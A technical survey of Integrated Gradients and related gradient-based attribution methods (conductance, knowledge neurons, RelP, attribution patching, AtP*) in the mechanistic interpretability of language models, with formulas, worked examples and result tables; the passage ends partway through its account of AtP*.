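# Integrated Gradients in the mechanistic interpretability of language models

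## How Integrated Gradients works, on inputs and on hidden neurons

Integrated Gradients divides a neural network's output among its inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. If a classifier labels a photograph "fireboat", the method gives each pixel an attribution, a number that measures how much the pixel contributed to the "fireboat" score. It remains the most widely used of the methods that add up gradients along a path, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Researchers who study language models have since used it to score hidden neurons and the connections between a model's components.

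One motive for attributing a model's output to its inputs is debugging. *Analyzing deep neural networks using attribution* (Sundararajan, 2022) describes a model for detecting cancer in X-rays that was relying heavily on marks the radiologists had made. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer what a network computes, so they similarly ask which internal parts an output depends on. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) traces much of the interest to uses such as medical diagnosis and legal reasoning, where the reason for an output matters as much as the output.

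The gradient of an output with respect to a number in the network is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, takes little compute because it finds the gradients for all inputs or neurons in one backward pass.

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block has several attention heads, which carry information from one word of the text to another. The feed-forward block consists of neurons, often thousands, each producing one number, its activation. Both blocks add their results to a running sum called the residual stream, which later blocks read. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that the stream at any layer therefore combines the outputs of all earlier components, so a researcher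 can study each one separately.

The direct way to test whether a component affects a model's output is to change its activation. In zero-ablation, the researcher sets an activation to zero and measures how the output changes. Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail and call for different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in the city of" (the corrupted one). The researcher copies one activation from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and measures how much the answer changes. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) calls activation patching one of the field's foundational techniques, though *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results depend on the choice of prompts, the kind of corruption and the metric. Each patch also requires another run of the model, so when there are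 many thousands of components to test, a method that scores them all from a few gradients is attractive.

### The axioms and the formula

Sundararajan and colleagues consider a network that computes a function F, an input x with features x₁ to xₙ, and a baseline x′, which is a reference input containing nothing the network detects. An attribution method returns one number per feature. The setup includes a baseline because people who call something a cause are comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

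An obvious candidate is to multiply each feature by its gradient. For a linear model this is what practitioners already do with coefficients. But it breaks an axiom that the 2017 paper calls Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in just one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Take a network with one input,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and x is the only thing that could have raised it, yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0 and so is the attribution. This is saturation: the output has levelled off, so a small nudge does nothing although a larger change would matter.

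Two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid saturation by using finite differences between input and baseline. But they violate a second axiom, Implementation Invariance, which requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. Gradients satisfy it because, by the chain rule, multiplying rates of change through any intermediate steps gives the same result. The chain rule does not hold in general for finite differences, and Sundararajan and colleagues presented two small, equivalent networks and showed that each method gave the two networks different attributions.

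Their own method keeps the gradient but takes it at every point on the straight line from baseline to input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i as α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input), and the factor in front is the feature's input value minus its baseline value. In the example, the point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

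That 1 equals f(2) − f(0), and in general the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). If g(α) is the output at the point x′ + α(x − x′), then by the chain rule g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient for feature i at that point. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, which by the fundamental theorem of calculus equals g(1) − g(0), or F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness. It puts attributions in the same units as the output, so an attribution of 0.3 means 0.3 units of output.

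The original proof of completeness assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is not quite enough. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) gave the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 even though its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They proved completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, provided F is differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. The function max(x, y) fails this second condition on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because it has a kink wherever x = y and the whole path lies on that line.

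### Is it the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed from a branch of economics that studies how participants in a joint project should split its cost. In that setting, F is the cost, each xᵢ is one participant's demand, and the attributions are the participants' bills. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero is a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

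Any curve from baseline to input defines an attribution method, called a path method. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients in two steps. First, citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, they stated that only path methods satisfy Implementation Invariance, completeness, linearity (attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of the attributions) and a rule that features the function ignores get zero. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit. Lerma and Lucas worked through an example that illustrates the second step, using F = x₁x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The credit for x₁ is the area under the path and the credit for x₂ is the area above it, so a path that sags below the diagonal gives x₁ less credit than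 x₂, while the straight line gives each feature ½.

Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that, if averaging over many paths is allowed, the Shapley-Shubik method also satisfies the axioms. This method switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. Its results can differ from those of Integrated Gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input, while Shapley-Shubik splits it evenly. They admitted that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They objected to Shapley-Shubik mainly because of the computation it requires, since the number of orderings grows factorially with the number of features.

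Both steps had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron*, showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem concerns costs that never fall when demand rises and bills that are never negative, whereas a network's output can rise or fall as an input increases. Attribution along a path that doubles back satisfies all four axioms but can still give an input negative credit in a function that only increases, which no average of one-directional paths can do. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that forbids negative credit in such functions.

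On the second step, Lerma and Lucas noticed that symmetry constrains the path only when the two features share both their baseline value and their input value, and that the path may bend everywhere else. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed the gap by requiring that attributions not depend on units, so that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. They also proved that three other sets of axioms single out the method. One set starts from simple products such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, for which Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives it one half.

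The uniqueness claim therefore holds in several versions, each relying on at least one axiom that a reader could reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) made a related point about the Shapley value. It found that several methods in use appealed to the same uniqueness theorem but gave very different results, because they modelled the absence of a feature differently. Integrated Gradients similarly allows different baselines, and none of the theorems above determines which one to use.

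### Why axioms, and how to run the method

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they distrusted empirical tests of attribution methods. One common test scrambles the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. But the scrambled picture may resemble nothing the network saw in training, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But the network may also be using the surroundings. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, pixels on the leaf received credit too. They reported that no test they could think of distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from artefacts of the altered data.

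The axioms address only the first of those three. A network can still misbehave, and a user who picks a poor baseline can get misleading attributions that satisfy every axiom.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, advised choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score is not enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and attributions measured from that baseline would carry traces of the picture. They suggested a black image for vision models and the all-zero embedding for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word). No actual word has that embedding, so the text baseline is not a valid input, but they defended it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, with zero as the limit. Lundstrom and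 colleagues noted a drawback of the black baseline. Each pixel's attribution is multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between its values in the input and the baseline, so pixels that are already black, such as those in a blackbird's feathers, receive no attribution.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 percent of the integral. They advised users to check that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) and to take more steps if they do not. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear. In a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they seek, the attributions mostly matched expectations, with "how many" indicating a numeric answer. The attributions also showed that the classifier wrongly treated the name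 "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### From inputs to hidden neurons

A year later Sundararajan took the method inside the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the conductance of a hidden neuron y as the part of the Integrated Gradients attribution that flows through it:

Cond_y(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The input still moves in a straight line from baseline to x. At each point, the formula multiplies the output's sensitivity to the neuron by the neuron's sensitivity to each input feature, then sums the results over all features and points. Completeness still holds, so the conductances of all neurons in one layer sum to F(x) − F(x′). Conductance also handles saturation. Suppose y = 2x and the output is the smaller of y and 1 (the paper prints "max", but the arithmetic requires the minimum). With baseline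 0 and input 1, the gradient with respect to y at the input is 0, but the conductance of y is 1.

Having argued in 2017 that empirical tests confuse the method with the model, Sundararajan now needed some, since nobody had a uniqueness theorem for conductance. The main one was ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 photographs and an object-recognition network, and for each photograph picked the ten filters with the highest conductance (a filter is a group of neurons that look for one pattern across the whole image). They switched these off one at a time and recorded the drop in the score of the top label. Then they repeated the exercise with three rival measures. The correlations between measure and drop were:

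| Measure of importance | Object recognition | Sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence (average gradient, ignoring how far the neuron moved) | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The simplest gradient measure performed best on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues called this an artefact, because switching off a single filter is close to taking a gradient in one large step. That seems fair if the aim is to measure some broader notion of importance. But a single gradient predicted the effects of zero-ablation better than the integral did, and with less computation. Attribution patching later built on the same kind of estimate.

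Two further results support conductance more clearly. Switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the network's label, whereas removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues also trained small classifiers on just five filters. Across four sets of labels, classifiers using filters chosen by conductance reached 69 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the accuracies were 88 and 84 percent. This second test involves no ablation, so the objection about ablation artefacts does not apply to it.

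Conductance was slow to compute as first written, which is why the ablation study stopped at 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over input features is just the chain rule for the neuron's own movement along the path. The formula collapses to

Cond_y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

In practice, the code steps from the baseline to the input. At each step, it multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron by the change in the neuron's activation since the last step, and it adds up these products over all steps. One backward pass per step gives the gradients for every neuron in the layer.

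Conductance did less well in Shrikumar and colleagues' test on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their baseline values and compared the change in output with the change the scores predicted. In the first layer, the mean error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for a single gradient times the neuron's difference from baseline. In the second layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. DeepLIFT did better than both, with errors of 422.2 and 145.7, and ran in about 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance with ten steps. Shrikumar and colleagues warned against generalising from the near-tie between conductance and the single gradient, since a single gradient fails under saturation. They had also measured the output before its final squashing function to avoid saturation, which removed much of the reason to integrate.

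Integrated Gradients can also be applied to a hidden layer by treating that layer as the input and moving its activations in a straight line, as Dai and colleagues do with single neurons in their search for knowledge neurons. In conductance, only the input moves in a straight line, and the hidden activations follow whatever curve results, which may double back, as Lundstrom and colleagues noted. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by researchers at a safety lab, defends using the straight line in the hidden layer to measure how strongly features in one layer affect features in another. The researchers argue that hidden layers have no natural coordinate axes, so if one rotates the axes until the activation lies along a single axis, that axis should get all the credit, and that only the straight line guarantees this. Their proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem, so it has the same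 gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found.

Choosing a baseline is harder for hidden layers than for images, because a hidden layer has no equivalent of a black image. Zero is the simplest choice, but a layer that receives zeros may not output zeros, so the attributions at successive layers can have different totals. The average activation over a dataset has a similar problem. Apollo Research had no principled way to choose a baseline. One commenter on the post doubted that completeness is worth wanting at all. Someone replied, without much confidence, that numbers with no fixed total can hardly be called attributions.

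## Finding knowledge neurons: Dai et al. and their critics

A language model that completes "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin" must hold that fact somewhere in its weights. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used Integrated Gradients to look for such facts in BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. They built on a proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that a feed-forward block works like a memory with keys and values. The block's first layer of weights (the keys) determines how strongly each neuron activates on a given text, and its second layer (the values) determines what each active neuron adds to the residual stream. If the proposal is right, a handful of neurons might express a given fact, and Dai and colleagues called these knowledge neurons.

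### The search

Their version of BERT has 12 blocks with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They scored the neurons at the position of the blank, where the model predicts the answer. For a neuron w whose actual activation is w̄, the score is

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂w)(αw̄) dα

where P is the probability of the correct answer. This is the Integrated Gradients formula with a baseline of zero, applied to a neuron instead of an input. The program approximates the integral from the gradients at 20 evenly spaced activations, the last of which is w̄.

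A neuron can score highly because of the prompt's grammar or one of its words. To filter out such neurons, Dai et al. scored several paraphrases of each fact, assuming that diverse paraphrases have little in common except the fact. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the top score. They then kept only those that passed this test on more than 70 percent of the paraphrases. They raised or lowered this second cut-off for each relation (such as "capital of") until its facts had two to five neurons on average, so they partly chose the small number of neurons per fact in advance.

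The facts came from PARAREL, a dataset of expert-written paraphrase templates. It supplied 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts in 34 relations. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure but scored each neuron by its activation.

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
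| Neurons shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability with these neurons at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change with their activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The percentages are relative, so a typical drop would lower a probability from 0.50 to about 0.35. An open-source replication, *knowledge-neurons*, got similar results on a slightly different BERT, except that suppression affected unrelated facts slightly more. Its developer suspected that some of the "unrelated" prompts expressed the same fact.

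Activation is a weak baseline, though, as Dhamdhere and colleagues' ablation tests had shown. Dai and colleagues did not try multiplying a single gradient by the activation, which had done best in those tests, so their comparison cannot show whether averaging 20 gradients was worth the extra computation.

Dai et al. also measured the neurons' activation on sentences from the web. It averaged 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on sentences chosen only for containing the subject. For Ireland and Dublin, the neurons were most active on sentences that called Dublin the capital, and much less active on sentences that mentioned both names but described Dublin as a place to visit.

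Dai and colleagues then edited the model in two case studies. To change a fact, they altered the value weights of that fact's knowledge neurons, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of the new one. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and in 34.4% the intended answer became its top prediction. The same edit on random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

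To erase a whole relation, Dai et al. zeroed the value weights of the 20 knowledge neurons that appeared most often among its facts. They measured the result in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
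| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

Perplexities of 1,450 and 2,279 mean that BERT predicted people's birthplaces and occupations very poorly even before erasure, so there was little knowledge to erase. In the other two rows, which are more informative, erasure raised perplexity by 37% for citizenship and 141% for work location. Erasing work location also did the most damage to other relations.

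### What the formula measures

The formula in the paper changes one neuron and leaves all the others in its layer at their actual values. P is then a function of a single number, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα = P(w̄) − P(0)

This is exactly the effect of zero-ablation, which can be measured without gradients by running the model once more with the neuron set to zero. Choosing neurons by this effect would also make the suppression test partly circular, since the researchers would be selecting neurons whose removal lowers the probability and then removing them. The doubling test and the web sentences would not have that problem.

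The reported running time suggests that the code doesn't scale neurons one at a time. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts. Scaling 36,864 neurons separately, in 20 steps, on nine prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient computations, or 500,000 per second, which is far too fast for the hardware they used. If the code scales all 3,072 neurons of a layer together, one backward pass gives all their gradients, and a fact needs only 12 layers × 20 steps × 9 prompts = 2,160 passes. That would be Integrated Gradients proper, along the straight line in a layer's activation space that Apollo Research defends. The scores in a layer would add up to P at the actual activations minus P with all of that layer's neurons at zero.

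The two versions can give very different scores. Take two neurons a and b, an output f = min(1, a + b), actual values a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero. If only a moves from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, f stays at 1, so a scores 0. By symmetry, b also scores 0. If both move together, a = b = α and the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient with respect to a is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so a scores 0.5. b also scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full output of 1.

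One-at-a-time scores can also add up to more than the output. With f = max(0, a + b − 1), the output is again 1, but removing either neuron brings it to 0. Each neuron then scores 1, for a total of 2, while joint scaling again gives 0.5 each. A researcher who plans to remove a single neuron needs the one-at-a-time score. Joint scaling is better for dividing up the credit, because the one-at-a-time scores of zero in the min example would suggest that neither neuron contributed.

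In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga found that output probabilities respond roughly linearly to changes in individual neurons. A linear response has the same gradient at every step, so one gradient is enough. Saturation, the main reason for integrating gradients, would then arise mostly when many neurons change together.

Joint scaling also reduces computation, because the number of passes depends on the number of layers and steps and does not grow with the number of neurons in a layer. This weakens the common complaint, repeated in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, that Integrated Gradients needs too much computation for models with millions of neurons.

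### Do the neurons hold knowledge?

Even a perfect attribution score would only show that a neuron affects an answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues tested whether such neurons store facts by running the same search on grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used 1,000 sentences in which a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") must agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses", and treated the determiner as the answer.

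The search found one neuron for the plural and another for the singular. It selected the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". It never selected either neuron for the opposite number. Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several", which were not used in the search.

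The attribution method succeeded here, since it found neurons with a consistent effect that carried over to new words, but the results weaken the claim that neurons store facts. The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons and were about as concentrated, so the evidence that a neuron stores a fact is no better than the evidence that a neuron stores a rule of grammar. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often before plurals, so the neuron does not follow the grammatical rule. Niu and colleagues concluded that these neurons hold patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that such patterns are not knowledge.

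Dai and colleagues' results on web sentences partly answer this objection. The neurons were much less active when "Ireland" and "Dublin" only appeared together, so co-occurrence cannot fully explain their activity. However, the sentences that activated them most contained the word "capital", so the neurons may have been responding to that word.

Niu and colleagues also objected that the edits rarely change what the model predicts. BERT ranked the right word above the wrong one in 100% of the sentences before they suppressed the grammar neurons and in 94.8% afterwards, the largest drop in any of their grammar tests. For facts, they cited an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Dai and colleagues had reported 34.4%, which is within that range. They presented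 their edits as a proof of concept and expected that including more neurons would help. It might, but if changing a fact takes many more neurons, it is harder to say that the fact is stored in four.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, an editing method that does not use Integrated Gradients to choose what to edit. After they used it to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when a sentence began with "Ottawa". This is evidence against treating feed-forward weights as a store of facts, but it has no bearing on Integrated Gradients.

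### Several neurons for one fact

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, found a different problem with the idea that a fact has one location. They located knowledge neurons in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, then suppressed them singly and in pairs. In some pairs, suppressing either neuron had little effect, but suppressing both greatly reduced the probability of the right answer. They called the neurons in these pairs degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. Because a multilingual model might store a fact once per language, they also searched monolingual BERT and GPT-2, and found such pairs there too.

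This is the min(1, a + b) example in a real network. Scoring the neurons one at a time would give both a score close to zero, and the threshold would discard them. Yet Chen and colleagues found the pairs among neurons that their attribution method had already selected. This suggests that their program also scales neurons jointly, although they print the same one-neuron formula and their baseline is not zero, which makes the inference less secure.

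Degenerate neurons count against the simplest version of the storage claim, but they also weaken Niu and colleagues' point about failed edits. If a model has a backup for a fact, suppressing a few neurons that help express it should often leave the model's answer unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also looked for neurons that the method selected for the same fact in both English and Chinese. They scored each edit by how much it changed the intended fact relative to an unrelated one. In multilingual BERT, editing the shared neurons scored 7.175 on the Chinese data, compared with 2.292 for editing neurons located in just one language and measuring the effect in the other. A pattern of English word pairs seems unlikely to carry over to Chinese in this way, but the scores on the English data were nearly equal, at 2.359 and 2.139.

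Their attribution method used the neuron's activation with one word of the prompt masked as the baseline, where the original used zero, and added up the results over all the words. On the same kind of score, multilingual BERT's result rose from 3.944 to 4.035 in English and from 5.579 to 10.285 in Chinese. They had also introduced separate thresholds for each language, so it is unclear how much of the Chinese gain came from the baseline.

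### Neuron circuits and RelP

The same group later moved away from neurons, arguing in *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) that features, which can be spread over many neurons, are better units for studying factual knowledge. Many researchers obtain features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They usually take this extra step because a circuit built from raw neurons would be too large to be useful.

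Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the feed-forward block's outputs, which earlier studies had used. In those outputs, the second layer of weights has already mixed the neurons together. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest scorers as the circuit and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained on 40 new pairs.

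With Integrated Gradients as the scoring method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which leaves the forward pass unchanged and alters the backward pass instead of averaging gradients. During the backward pass, RelP treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the gating part of the activation function as constants. Where two signals multiply each other, it halves the gradient. It then multiplies the resulting gradient by the neuron's change from its baseline.

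For a product ab with a baseline of zero, RelP's halving has the same effect as integration. At a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the gradient with respect to a is αb. This averages b/2 over the line, so Integrated Gradients gives a the attribution ab/2. RelP halves the gradient at the input, which is b, and gets the same attribution with a single backward pass. Arora and colleagues proved that RelP's attributions, like those of Integrated Gradients, satisfy completeness.

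RelP circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the behaviour. RelP did better than Integrated Gradients in nearly every setting, including one with a baseline of zero and no second prompt, and it came first on the MIB benchmark. It also outperformed a variant of Integrated Gradients on connections between neurons. However, the comparison used only ten steps for Integrated Gradients, which is below the range that Sundararajan and colleagues had found sufficient. More steps might narrow the gap but would require more computation, and Integrated Gradients already needs ten times as much as RelP.

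The researchers then used RelP to study how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires two facts. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

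One neuron in the capital group had a similar role across their 50 questions of this kind. Changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of them. Such a neuron contributes to many facts without storing any particular one, which fits the overlap Dai and colleagues had measured in BERT between the neurons for facts of the same relation.

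## Attribution patching and AtP*: estimating an intervention from one gradient

Dai and colleagues measured each neuron against an activation of zero. Activation patching makes a narrower comparison, between two similar prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of a model that deal with the landmark, but not those that only detect that the text is English.

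The drawback is that every patch needs its own forward pass. In AtP\*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B, a large DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words and pieces of words). Each neuron is counted once per token because it has a separate activation at each one.

### Nanda's estimate

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper approximation, which grew out of work at the AI company Anthropic in early 2022. The researcher runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt, and stores all the activations. One backward pass on the corrupted prompt then gives the gradient of a metric M with respect to every activation. M is usually the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The estimated effect of copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is

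(a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken at the corrupted prompt.

If a component outputs several numbers, its estimate is the sum of the products. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so a 100-token prompt gives 120,000 head outputs to patch, each requiring its own forward pass. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so estimating all the effects is about 30,000 times faster than patching every output. Nanda admitted that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones.

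Nanda tested the estimate on GPT-2 Small using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The clean prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct next word is "John". The estimates were close to the real patching effects for the outputs of attention heads, the quantities inside the heads and most whole layers. They were poor for the residual stream and the first feed-forward block.

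Nanda mainly blamed LayerNorm for the failure on the residual stream. LayerNorm rescales the stream to a fixed length before each block reads it. Suppose that length is 1 and a patch replaces the stream (1, 0) with (0, 1). Rescaling changes neither vector, so the correct result is (0, 1). But stretching or shrinking (1, 0) doesn't affect its rescaled version, so the gradient there is zero along the first coordinate. The linear estimate therefore adds the new component without removing the old one, and predicts (1, 1).

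Treating LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, as RelP does, gives the right answer here. Kramár and colleagues worked out that this generally improves the estimate when a patch turns the vector by more than 60 degrees, but often worsens it when the patch is small.

The first feed-forward block has a different problem. In GPT-2 Small, it seems to act as an extension of the embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly between one token's embedding and another's.

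Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to find candidate components, which the researcher would then check by real patching. A false positive then does little harm because the check exposes it. A false negative is worse because nobody checks a component that seems unimportant.

### One gradient or an average?

Attribution patching is a first-order Taylor estimate that uses the gradient at either the clean or the corrupted activation and assumes the gradient is constant between them. The formula has the same form as gradient × (input − baseline), with the clean activation as the input and the corrupted activation as the baseline. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the line between the two activations.

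Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues copy corrupted activations into the clean run, so they take the gradient on the clean run, and their estimates have the opposite sign. If the corrupted activation is zero, their estimate is minus the gradient times the clean activation. Gradient times activation was the measure that best predicted the effect of zero-ablation in Dhamdhere and colleagues' tests.

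Nanda called Integrated Gradients a favourite among gradient-based methods and wrote that it "easily transfers to model internals", but did not use it in the post.

An attention weight is an example of where averaging gradients could help. At each token, an attention head forms a query and compares it with a key from every token it can read. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one score s changes, its weight follows a sigmoid curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with s measured relative to the other scores. Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one.

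| | Change in the weight from clean to corrupted |
|---|---|
| True change | −0.88 |
| Gradient at the clean prompt | −0.02 |
| Gradient at the corrupted prompt | −0.84 |
| Average of five gradients | −0.78 |

The average uses the gradients at s = −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6. At s = 6 the weight is already 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, so the clean-end estimate misses nearly the whole effect. The corrupted-end estimate is better than the average only because that end happens to lie on a steep part of the curve. With a corrupted score of −6, both ends would be flat, and either gradient would give an estimate of about 0.03 when the true change is 0.995.

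Averaging has also changed the results of real experiments. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that attribution patching estimates were negatively correlated with measured patching effects in fully trained models, and used Integrated Gradients to address this. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the main comparison was a difference in how similar two sets of attributions were. With one gradient, the difference was 0.06, and its confidence interval included zero. The difference was 0.31 with four gradients and 0.26 with seven.

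If only one component moves along the path, the integral equals the effect of patching that component, just as Dai and colleagues' printed formula equals the effect of zero-ablation. But approximating the integral by averaging gradients over ten steps takes ten forward and ten backward passes per component, while patching the component directly takes one forward pass. Moving all the components together takes only ten forward and ten backward passes in total, but it measures a joint change rather than the effect of patching each component alone.

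### The two repairs in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues kept the single gradient and repaired it in two places where it produced false negatives. They called the result AtP*.

One of AtP*'s corrections handles saturated attention. For each query, AtP* combines the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run, recomputes the softmax and records how much each attention weight changes. It then multiplies these changes by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights. For each key, it does the same with the key from the corrupted run and the queries from the clean run. In the example above, this gives the exact change in the attention weight, −0.88, and AtP* linearly approximates only the effect of that change on the metric.

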